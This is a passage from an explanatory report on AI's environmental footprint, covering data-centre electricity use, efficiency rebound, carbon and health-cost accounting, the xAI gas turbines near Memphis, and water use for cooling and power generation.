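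Most of the electricity must go to something other than ordinary chat. Better measurement of chatbot replies will not close the gap, because the average reply would have to use about 40 Wh, which is over a hundred times the published figures and close to Couch's estimate for a whole session with a coding agent.

| Possible use | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | At three developers, final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing spent on research and development (Ostrovsky) | Electricity used for research and development |
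| Agents and long reasoning | A task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply (Spencer and Singh) | Number of tasks and the energy each one uses |
| Images and video | An image can take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much (Spencer and Singh) | Number, length and resolution |
| AI inside other products | Search engines, customer support and business software increasingly run it (Spencer and Singh) | Number of requests and size of models |
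| Non-generative AI and scientific computing | Both can run on accelerators | Their share of accelerator time |
| Idle and reserve machines | A server draws power even when it has no work | Utilisation of AI servers |

Coding agents alone are unlikely to explain the gap in 2025. The gap is about 400 GWh a day, enough for 10 billion sessions at Couch's 41 Wh, or nearly 700 million at the 600 Wh of Hausfather's median session. Both numbers look far too high for a year in which ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, most of them presumably much simpler than a coding session. The other uses must account for much of the total.

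The share of AI's electricity that goes to training is particularly hard to determine. Spencer and Singh write that the balance has shifted "decisively" from training to inference, but they give no breakdown. Elsewhere they report that none of the companies that publish energy per query has shown how it will divide its planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. Final training runs also account for a small share of developers' computing, so estimates based on those runs alone would miss most of the electricity used to build models.

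Kauf instead infers use from hardware, arguing that investment and projected electricity use imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". This may be right, but companies could also have ordered more hardware than their customers will need, so the same electricity projection can't serve as evidence that demand for agents will appear.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total use has still risen. They attribute part of the growth in adoption to the efficiency gains, a dynamic they call the Jevons paradox. The name comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

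The rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency increases use, which offsets part or all of the saving. Suppose a service answers 100 requests at 1 Wh each, and a new design halves the energy per request. If nothing else changes, the service saves 50 Wh. If the lower cost attracts 40 more requests, the service uses 70 Wh and saves only 30, so the rebound is 40%. If it attracts 140 more, the service uses 120 Wh, more than the original 100, and the rebound is 140%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox.

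The tenfold annual gain is plausible for short chat replies, but applying it to all AI work would be a guess. Spencer and Singh cite research finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. They also find that leading AI chips do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. Together these give slightly less than a fourfold improvement. Better serving, such as fuller batches and more caching, could supply the rest, and Google's 33-fold drop suggests that the total can be larger, at least for the median text prompt.

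If it did apply to everything, AI-focused sites would have had to do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind to use 50% more electricity in 2025. Major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over about a year. Heavier use per person and more demanding tasks could account for the difference, but so could training, which does not depend on the number of requests.

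None of this shows that efficiency caused the growth. Models became more capable over the same period, which may have led people to use them more. Companies also offered chatbots free, investors financed a building boom, and at least 37 US states offered tax incentives for data centres. These causes are hard to separate because the same research often makes models both cheaper and better. Ostrovsky looks beyond price and suggests that developers have more than offset the savings by building much larger models, whose greater abilities then attract more customers.

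Electricity also costs too little to drive a large rebound on its own. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year if spread over an assumed five years. Supplying one kilowatt non-stop for a year costs about $700 at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. A chip that halved the electricity bill and changed nothing else would therefore lower the combined cost by only about 4%. Software that halves the computing per request would save more, because it reduces spending on chips as well as power. If there is a strong rebound, it probably works mainly through cheaper computing.

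Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that production of the specialised memory in AI chips can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. When chips are scarce and companies are running every one they can get, a more efficient model lets them serve more requests with the same machines, and electricity use hardly changes. Electricity use grows because companies add hardware, which they might have done almost as fast with less efficient models. Efficiency matters more over several years, when it affects how much hardware is worth buying.

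Spencer and Singh describe a paradox in which greater efficiency lowers the cost of AI and people respond by using more of it, but their scenarios do not include this response. Their High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI and other digital services as the central projection, but with more efficient models and equipment. In this case, data centres use 868 TWh in 2030 instead of 945 TWh, a saving of 8%.

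The evidence therefore shows that efficiency and total use rose together. Some rebound is very likely, since the cost per token has fallen by orders of magnitude and many uses could not have been afforded before, but whether the rebound exceeds 100% is unknown. A provider could learn much by offering the same model at randomly varied prices and recording how many tokens customers used. This would measure only how existing customers respond, not how lower costs affect investment or the size of the next model.

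### How reliable the forecasts have been

The IEA's previous forecast, *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), projected that data-centre electricity use would grow by around 15% a year from 2024, reaching 945 TWh in 2030. Estimated growth in 2025 was 17%, close to the projection. This is a fairly weak test of the forecast, because it covers only one of the six years and the 2025 figure comes from the agency's own model. The four largest operators whose reports feed into the analysis had not yet published their electricity use for that year.

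The forecast for AI seems less reliable than the forecast for all data centres. The agency had expected the electricity use of accelerated servers, those fitted with AI chips, to grow by 30% a year, but electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025. The two categories differ, and growth could start fast and still average 30%. But the current projection holds only if growth at AI-focused sites slows to about 25% a year. Spencer and Singh expect shortages to slow it, because transformers take two to three years to arrive and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

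Gartner estimates that data centres used 447 TWh in 2025, 38 TWh less than the agency's estimate, yet it expects them to use more than 1,200 TWh by 2030, about a quarter more than the agency projects. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Spencer and Singh project the same figure for the installed capacity of all US data centres combined, including those not used for AI. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 outlook again found that demand could double by 2030.

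Lists of planned projects are a poor basis for a forecast. In Texas, requests to connect large users of electricity, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Spencer and Singh warn that developers may build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects. Their own projections for worldwide data-centre use range from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, widening to between 942 and 1,637 TWh in 2035.

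## Carbon emissions and air pollution

Power stations that burn coal or gas to supply data centres release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate wherever it is emitted, and other pollutants that harm people downwind. Much of this damage is an external cost.

### From kilowatt-hours to grams

Analysts estimate carbon emissions by multiplying electricity use by an emission factor:

emissions (g) = electricity (kWh) × emission factor (g per kWh)

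The emissions factor depends on two accounting choices. The first is whether to credit a company for the clean power it buys. Location-based accounting uses the local grid's mix of power sources, while market-based accounting subtracts the clean power the company has bought by contract. For Google's data centres in 2024, Elsworth and colleagues give a location-based factor of 345 g per kWh and a market-based factor of 94 g per kWh.

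The other choice is between average and marginal emissions. The average factor is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. The marginal factor counts only emissions from the plants that respond to one extra kilowatt-hour of demand. These are often gas or coal plants, because wind, solar and nuclear plants usually run whenever they can.

Average and marginal emission rates can give very different totals. De Vries-Gao calculates that Meta's 13 data centres in the United States used 10.6 TWh in 2023 and caused 3.67 million tonnes of emissions at average rates, or 345 g per kWh. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*, uses marginal rates for 13 US sites of an unnamed company, apparently Meta, and estimates 6.60 million tons for the same year, or roughly 600 g per kWh.

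| Accounting choice | Factor | Emissions from 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based, average | 345 g per kWh (Google, 2024; Meta's US sites, 2023) | 345 kg |
| Market-based | 94 g per kWh (Google, 2024) | 94 kg |
| Location-based, marginal | About 600 g per kWh (apparently Meta's US sites, 2023) | About 600 kg |

Location-based averages are best for dividing up a known total, because everyone's shares add up to what the grid emitted. Marginal rates better estimate the emissions a new data centre adds, at least at first. Over several years, steady extra demand also affects which power stations companies build, and short-run marginal rates leave that out. Market-based figures depend on the electricity contracts a company has paid for, and they reflect a real cut in emissions only if those contracts led to clean power that nobody would otherwise have generated.

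Google's figure of 0.03 g per median Gemini prompt uses a market-based emission factor of 94 g per kWh, at which the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity causes 0.023 g of emissions. Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 g for making the hardware and for Google's direct emissions, and round the total to 0.03 g. With the location-based factor, the electricity alone would cause 0.083 g and the total would be 0.093 g, nearly three times as much. Even at that rate, a billion such prompts a day would emit about 34,000 tonnes a year, a tiny fraction of any estimate for AI as a whole.

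### AI's total carbon footprint

De Vries-Gao starts from an estimate that AI systems drew 9.4 GW at the end of 2024 and could draw up to 23 GW by the end of 2025. A full year at those levels would use 82 or 201 TWh of electricity. At 396 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, AI systems would emit between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. For comparison, New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023.

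The low end assumes that AI's power demand did not grow during 2025, and the high end assumes that the machines in place in December had been running since January. If the power estimates are right, the true figure is probably between the two. Applying the same factor to the roughly 150 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 gives about 60 million tonnes.

The figure of 396 g per kWh is an average for all data centres. De Vries-Gao derived it from the IEA's estimate that the world's data centres used 460 TWh in 2024 and caused 182 million tonnes of emissions. Calculating a figure specific to AI would require knowing where the AI runs, which companies do not disclose in their reports. Of the 11 technology companies that de Vries-Gao examined, only Meta publishes both the electricity use and the location-based emissions of its data centres. Amazon reports 17.8 million tonnes of location-based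 emissions from purchased electricity, the most reported by any company in the group, but not how much electricity it used. ByteDance and CoreWeave publish no environmental reports.

Company-wide figures suggest that the average is about right. The American companies that report both emissions and electricity use emit 320 to 350 g per kWh, while the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu emit 570 and 640 g. Local grids vary much more. The grids that supply the US data centres of Apple, Google and Meta range from 170 to 460 g per kWh, which would put the emissions from 150 TWh between 26 and 69 million tonnes. Where AI runs is therefore about as important a source of uncertainty as how much electricity it uses.

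*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate. It attributes more than 105 million tonnes of carbon emissions over a year to 2,132 US data centres, or 548 g per kWh. De Vries-Gao doubts the 548 g figure because it is well above an earlier estimate of 437 g for 2018, even though grids have become cleaner since. At the US grid average of 321 g, the same electricity would have caused about 62 million tonnes.

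The IEA projects that emissions from all data centres will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of the world's emissions from electricity generation.

### Making the hardware

De Vries-Gao counts only the emissions from running AI systems. Manufacturing hardware accounts for 23% of the carbon footprint of information technology in general, but for less in data centres because they use so much electricity. If the share for AI were also 23%, manufacturing would add about 18 million tonnes to the 60 million from electricity.

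In Google's figures, this share depends on the accounting method. Hardware and direct emissions account for 0.010 g per prompt, which is about 30% of the market-based total but only 11% of the location-based one. The 0.010 g figure covers AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, but Elsworth and colleagues do not mention the concrete and steel in the buildings.

The French developer Mistral has published a wider life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model, produced with the French environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4. The assessment is meant to cover manufacturing as well as operation. Elsworth and colleagues cite its result of 1.14 g for a 400-token reply, which is 12 times Google's location-based figure. The assessment also covers training, but the 1.14 g excludes it because the figure measures the marginal impact of one more reply.

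If all of the 1.14 g came from electricity, Mistral's reply would have used about 3.3 Wh at Google's location-based emissions rate. That is around ten times the median that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for an ordinary reply. Either Mistral's service uses much more electricity per reply, or manufacturing contributes a large part of the emissions. The two companies also report different things, since Google gives a median over real prompts of any length.

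### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Some developers generate their own power from natural gas rather than wait for a grid connection. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) cites a count of 189 GW of gas capacity in development to power US data centres directly, nearly double the total six months earlier. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, and its satellite tracking suggests that only about a fifth of the US projects have started clearing land or building.

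A gas turbine burns fuel at a temperature high enough for some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, is harmful to breathe. Nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone, and over several hours some of them turn into particulate nitrate, a component of fine particles (PM2.5). These particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs and enter the blood. Turbines also emit some fine particles directly.

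Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting ammonia and passing the mixture over a catalyst, which converts the oxides into nitrogen and water. SCR adds cost, and any ammonia that escapes can form particles.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case is Colossus 1, the first large data centre built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the site had 35 gas turbines without Clean Air Act permits or the usual pollution controls. xAI had applied for permits for 15 of them. Gas Outlook reports that thermal images taken in April suggested 33 were running.

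Researchers disagreed about the effect on the city's air. At TIME's request, a University of Tennessee team compared satellite data from before and after June 2024 and found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3% and peak levels in the immediate surroundings by 79%. The Daily Memphian reported in *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true* that Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis had modelled the exhaust and found no threat to local air quality if xAI's own emission figures were accurate. According to The Mainstream (2025), the modelling predicted an increase in fine particles of about 1% in two neighbourhoods where levels were already elevated, and two days of monitoring in June 2025 matched the predictions.

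These findings are compatible, because a plume can cause high peaks near its source and hardly change the average a few miles away. But neither is strong evidence. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the turbines' effect from the effects of changes in weather or traffic, and two days of monitoring could easily miss the worst conditions.

Qiang and colleagues used a better design to study a newer and larger set of turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power Colossus 2 from just across the state line. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and their combined capacity reached about 1.5 GW in May 2026 and 1.8 GW in July. The team compared nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 km of the turbines with those in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, then compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years. This removes most of the effect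 of seasons and regional weather.

From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by 49% of its earlier average (95% confidence interval about 26% to 74%). A second satellite also measured a rise, the most anomalous at any of 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. The satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the top of the lower atmosphere, so the rise in the air that people breathe may differ from 49%.

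The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is strong. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added capacity. Two nearby power stations would have needed to emit 75 times as much as they did to produce it, and earlier construction at the site had no detectable effect. Winds were below 3 metres a second in 37% of the observation opportunities, but these accounted for about three-quarters of the increase, so the results of a short monitoring campaign depend heavily on the weather.

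About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was largest. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are non-Hispanic Black and 27% live below the federal poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that was recently active is 25 km from the turbines.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines emit about 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, or 1,900 tonnes a year. Using an air-quality model, they estimate that these emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The estimate rises to 8.5 deaths when they use a newer study of how particles affect death rates. Both estimates cover only particulate nitrate and leave out directly emitted particles, ozone and any direct effect of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma. More than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than 150 km from the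 site.

Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Per unit of electricity, nitrogen oxides from the turbines do 3.6 times as much damage as those from the grid. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines and the grid did about equal damage, because the regional grid still burns coal. On-site generation changes where pollution is emitted and the mix of pollutants, and with SCR it would do less damage than grid power.

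The rules gave xAI little reason to install the controls. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on a new turbine takes 9 to 10 years to prevent enough damage to cover its cost, and over 30 years its benefits are about one and a half times the cost. If the turbine stays at a site for only a year or two, SCR prevents far too little damage there to justify the cost. If Mississippi counted only the damage to its own residents, the benefits over 30 years would be less than a third of the cost.

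In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines illegally. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs, puts the potential emissions of those 27 turbines at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and up to 180 tons of fine particles a year.

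In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and end it, and the Department of Defense called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the federal government could join but could not dismiss the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the plant is not a "mobile source" exempt from permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has yet to rule on penalties or pollution controls.

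A state order bars new temporary turbines and sets removal dates for the existing ones. All those with SCR must stop by the end of 2026, but most of those without it can stay until dates between March and July 2027, so the remaining temporary turbines will be dirtier on average. xAI is building a permanent plant on the site, which must use SCR. The NAACP cites an "independent study" that estimates the health damage from the plant's 41 turbines at $30 to $44 million a year. The blog Live in the Future reports that the study was commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit.

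### From pollution to health costs

Most data centres buy their power from the grid, so most of the air pollution they cause comes from power stations that may be far away. Han and colleagues estimate the resulting health costs for the whole United States. They divide the country into 14 grid regions and calculate data centres' share of each region's electricity use. If the share is 5%, they attribute 5% of the emissions from the region's power stations to data centres. They also add an estimate for diesel backup generators.

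A model from the US Environmental Protection Agency called COBRA does the rest. It estimates how far the pollutants spread and how much they raise fine particles in each county, then converts the increase into deaths and illnesses:

extra deaths = usual deaths × (e^(β × increase in PM2.5) − 1)

The increase in particle concentration is measured in micrograms per cubic metre. β expresses how strongly particles affect death rates, and is 0.00639 in the low estimate and 0.01133 in the high one. In a hypothetical county with 10,000 deaths a year, an increase of 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre would cause between 6 and 11 more deaths. COBRA then assigns a monetary value to each death, asthma attack or other outcome and adds up the values.

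The estimate for 2023 is 433 deaths and a total cost of $6.7 billion, with a range of $5.0 to $8.3 billion. This cost equals 3.8 cents per kWh, or 44% of what the data centres paid for their electricity, and 1.3% of the estimated health cost of burning fuel in US power stations, industry and buildings. Households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

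The paper's most prominent figure is a cost of more than $20 billion in 2028. This assumes data centres will use 580 TWh that year, which would require annual growth of about 37% from the IEA's figure of 224 TWh for 2025. The low scenario assumes 325 TWh and puts the cost at $11.7 billion. It would require annual growth of about 13%, which is much closer to recent rates. Both scenarios cover all data centres, so AI would account for only part of either cost.

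Other assumptions are harder to check. COBRA's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, and power stations may since have become cleaner or stayed open longer than projected. Because the results are based on average emissions, they cannot be used to predict what would happen if data centres used less electricity. For the unnamed company's 13 sites, a different model gave marginal health costs of $393 million. If the company is Meta, that is about 3.7 cents per kWh, close to the national average of 3.5 cents for grid power in the main estimate. This similarity gives the main estimate some support, although the second model counts only deaths.

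Assumptions about backup generators matter less, because the generators account for only 8% of the total cost. Han and colleagues assume that they emit 10% of what their permits allow, compared with about 7% in Virginia in 2023. The analysis leaves out on-site gas plants like the one in Southaven, and this omission will matter more if many developers build them. A health cost of several billion dollars a year is credible for US data centres, but it is modelled, and nobody has observed the deaths directly.

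Reducing carbon emissions does not always improve health, because the harm from particles depends on how many people live downwind. When Han and colleagues simulated moving a company's computing between its sites to minimise carbon emissions, emissions fell by 7% but health costs rose by 3%. Minimising health costs instead cut those costs by 26% and emissions by 1%.

### Emissions that AI could save elsewhere

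AI could also reduce emissions by helping other industries use less energy. For example, it can adjust industrial processes to waste less heat or help grid operators carry more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That saving, roughly 3,600 TWh, is well above the 942 to 1,637 TWh that Spencer and Singh project for all data centres in that year. If energy emissions also fell by 3%, the reduction would exceed the emissions from data centres, which are 2% of those from electricity alone.

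The 13 exajoules is a potential saving rather than a forecast, because it depends on companies overcoming the barriers to wider uptake. In an IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the obstacle. Much equipment is not connected to digital systems, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, enough to cancel some or all of the saving. The effect on carbon emissions would depend on which fuels were saved and which supplied the growth. Many of the savings would come from specialised control and forecasting systems, which can run without a generative model. Crediting these savings to generative AI would require evidence that it made them possible or made them happen sooner.

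## Water used for cooling and for generating power

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and many sites remove that heat by evaporating water. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations also evaporate water. The externalities can include a falling water table or a treatment plant that other customers have to fund.

### How cooling uses water

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the cooling of a typical large data centre as three loops. In the first, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to a second loop, which contains water cooled by a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator). The third loop carries heat from the chiller to the outdoors, often through a cooling tower, where warm water falls as a spray while air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest flows back to the chiller. Evaporation leaves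 minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and top up the tower.

A closed loop recirculates the same liquid. Companies can truthfully call a data centre's cooling "closed-loop" even if it evaporates a lot of water, because the loop that cools the servers may be closed while the outdoor loop ends in a cooling tower. A dry cooler avoids evaporation by blowing outdoor air over closed pipes, much like a car radiator, and needs little water after the first filling. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data centre takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

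### Withdrawal, consumption and power stations

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or other source. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Among 36 data centres that reported both, the median centre consumed 74% of what it withdrew (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*). The average for US public water supplies is about 12%.

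At power stations, withdrawal and consumption can differ far more. Some plants pass river water through once and return nearly all of it. Masanet cites withdrawal figures that reach more than 200 litres per kWh, while consumption stays below 5 litres per kWh for similar plants. An estimate that confuses the two measures can therefore be far too high or too low.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre uses on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. Some operators count all the water that comes in, while others subtract what they return. Google does the latter, and its average is 1.15 litres per kWh. The full calculation adds the power stations:

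water consumed (litres) = computing electricity × WUE + total electricity × water intensity of the grid

A grid's water intensity is the number of litres of water it consumes per kWh generated. Figures in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) imply an average of 1.95 litres per kWh for the grids that supply large US data centres.

Dry cooling saves water on site but usually uses more electricity, because the chiller has to work harder without evaporation. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that this can move water consumption to power stations. According to Quartz, Google says that water cooling cuts a data centre's energy use by roughly 10%. Without it, each kWh of computing would take about 0.12 kWh more electricity. Power stations would consume about 0.24 litres of water to generate that,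 while the site would save 1.15 litres. On an average grid, dry cooling therefore appears to save water overall, but it increases power demand and probably emissions.

Newer AI servers may ease the trade-off. Masanet explains that some can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, which a dry cooler can supply without a chiller when the outdoor air is about 40°C or cooler. Gaster (2026) writes in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* that cooling with almost no water is already available and only "a bit more expensive".

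### Water per prompt

Google's figure of 0.26 mL of water for the median Gemini prompt comes from multiplying energy by water usage effectiveness (WUE). Elsworth and colleagues subtracted 0.02 Wh of data-centre overhead from the prompt's 0.24 Wh, because WUE applies only to the energy used for computing. Multiplying the remaining 0.22 Wh by a WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh, or 1.15 mL per Wh, gives 0.25 mL. The small difference from 0.26 mL is probably due to rounding.

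This figure excludes the water that power stations consume. At 1.95 litres per kWh, generating the 0.24 Wh would consume another 0.47 mL and bring the total to 0.73 mL.

Google's WUE is also an average over many sites. At 2.5 litres per kWh, the highest US average in the projections Masanet reviewed, a hot site that relied on evaporation would use 0.55 mL per prompt for cooling alone. But Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water for new data centres where the local water source is at high risk, so a desert site may evaporate very little.

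Training would add to this water use. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh per message includes a share of the energy used in development. With Google's overhead and the same water rates, each message would use 0.63 mL on site and 1.8 mL in total. These water figures are rough because developers may train models at sites with quite different cooling.

| What the estimate counts | Water |
|---|---|
| Cooling on site, as Google reports it | 0.26 mL |
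| Cooling on site at 2.5 litres per kWh | 0.55 mL |
| Cooling and power stations | 0.73 mL |
| Cooling and power stations, for a 0.6 Wh message that includes a share of development | 1.8 mL |

Sam Altman has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.3 mL of water and 0.34 Wh of electricity. That is slightly less than 1 litre per kWh, so the water figure probably covers only cooling. Mistral's figure of 45 mL for a 400-token reply is far higher, but it also covers manufacturing.

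### The "bottle of water per email"

The claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email comes from a September 2024 Washington Post article. The newspaper worked with Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, and reported that GPT-4 used 519 mL to write 100 words (Crouse 2024, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*). The same group had earlier estimated, in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, that the older GPT-3 used 500 mL for every 10 to 50 replies. The Post called the exact burden "nearly impossible to quantify" (extract in the Water Education Foundation's *How much energy can AI use?*), but Fortune and others repeated the 519 mL figure without that caution.

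The Post's figure is based on the email using 0.14 kWh of electricity, according to the summary in illuminem's *A bottle of water per email*. That is 3.7 litres per kWh, which suggests that Ren counted the water used by power stations as well as for cooling. The rate is reasonable, since Google's WUE plus the water use of the average US grid comes to about 3 litres per kWh.

The problem is the assumed electricity use of 140 Wh, which is more than 500 times Google's metered 0.24 Wh. Efficiency gains explain only part of this gap, since Google's implied figure for May 2024 was only about 8 Wh. Masley argues in *I might have found the specific way* that the claim is 50 to 250 times too high. At the Post's rate of water use per watt-hour, a reply that takes 0.24 to 0.6 Wh would use 0.9 to 2.2 mL, so a bottle would cover roughly 230 to 580 replies.

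Google's 0.26 mL has become the usual replacement, but it covers only water used on site. PC Gamer reports that Ren accused the company of "hiding the critical information" by leaving out power stations, and Mukherjee (2026) repeated the objection in November 2026 in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. The objection is fair, because Elsworth and colleagues compared their on-site figure with an estimate of up to 50 mL that included power stations. Adding the water used by power stations to Google's figure narrows the gap from about 190-fold to 70-fold.

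A bottle of water is a more plausible amount for work with an AI agent. At 3 litres per kWh, Couch's median coding session of 41 Wh would use about 120 mL, and Hausfather's 600 Wh session would use about 1.8 litres. These estimates are as uncertain as the energy figures they are based on.

### A national estimate

Guidi and Dominici estimate that 472 large US data centres consume about 300 billion litres of water a year. They assumed that the sites run at an average of 66% of their combined 20 GW capacity, which amounts to 116 TWh a year. They also assumed that the sites use 1.25 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone, and that cooling consumes 0.8 litres of water per kWh used by that equipment. This gives 74 billion litres for cooling. They estimate that generating the electricity consumes another 226 billion litres, or three-quarters of the total, based on the mix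 of power plants on each regional grid. Other assumptions about efficiency and load produce totals from 205 to 451 billion litres. The sites run cloud services of all kinds, so AI accounts for only part of this water use. For AI alone, de Vries-Gao estimates 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres worldwide in 2025.

The cooling estimate uses the same water usage effectiveness (WUE) for every site because operators do not consistently publish their own. Guidi and Dominici checked it against older company reports, in which Google, Microsoft and Meta together disclosed about 25 billion litres. Google's use has grown since. Its named US sites alone consumed about 32 billion litres in 2025, according to the company data attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. That is 43% of the 74 billion litres estimated for all 472 sites, so either Google uses much more water than its competitors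 or the estimate is too low.

Hydropower creates a bigger uncertainty. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, but many also serve irrigation, flood control and recreation, and analysts disagree about how much of the loss to assign to electricity. Guidi and Dominici assign 8 litres to each kWh of hydropower. Assigning none lowers the national total to 202 billion litres and the power stations' share to 63%. Masanet shows that one data source can yield anything from 4.3 to 84 litres per kWh, depending on the accounting method. Applied to the same 472 sites, those two values would give totals of about 255 and 1,200 billion litres. Power stations consume more water than cooling does in every case, but the three-quarters share depends on the accounting method chosen for hydropower.

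The state-by-state figures in the study's supplement are less dependable, since they add up to more than the national total.

The German Marshall Fund's *Water and the AI Infrastructure Boom* gives a broader estimate, that all US data centres consumed 228 billion gallons (about 860 billion litres) of water in 2023. Americans used nearly 13 times as much to water their lawns.

### Why the place and the day matter

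The harm from water use depends on where and when the water is taken. Guidi and Dominici found that large cooling needs coincide with scarce water mainly in the western and south-central United States, whereas the heaviest water use for electricity from fossil-heavy grids is often in the east. A national total combines these regions, even though a wet year in Ohio does not refill an aquifer in Arizona. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 were in areas of high water stress.

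Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when supplies may be lowest. On its peak day, a data centre can need 3 to 30 times its daily average, according to Cooley and Shimabuku, while a hospital usually needs less than 3 times its average. The median site among the 65 they studied withdrew about 458,000 litres a day. If its peak were ten times as high, the local utility would need pipes and treatment capacity for 4.6 million litres a day, and most of that capacity would be unused for much of the year. Ren's team estimates that new water capacity for US data centres could cost $10 to $58 billion, Danelski reports. If operators do not cover that expense, other customers will pay for it.

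A large water system can easily absorb such a peak. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) compares peak cooling demand with local water capacity at ten US locations. It puts the ratio at 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, because the regional system is large. At another location, one facility would take a quarter of the new supply planned for its development zone. The ratio reflects the capacity of pipes and treatment works, so a low value does not mean that the river supplying them has water to spare.

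Water use varies widely among Google's data centres. In 2025, its campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 6.6 billion litres and consumed 5.1 billion, while its data centre in Mesa, Arizona, withdrew 73 million litres and consumed 37 million. According to Trellis, Google executives have attributed the high use in Council Bluffs to the size of the campus. A litre withdrawn in Mesa may do at least as much harm as one withdrawn in Council Bluffs, because Mesa is in a drought-stressed region and has capped industrial water use.

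Local opposition can change a data centre's design. Residents of Horndal, Sweden, objected years ago to a possible Google data centre drawing water from a nearby lake. When Google broke ground there in June 2026, it had chosen air cooling, PPC Land reports. Air cooling avoids the demand on the lake but probably increases the site's electricity use. Community groups have also fought projects over water in Tucson, Arizona, and Aragón, Spain, according to the German Marshall Fund.

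### Missing facility data

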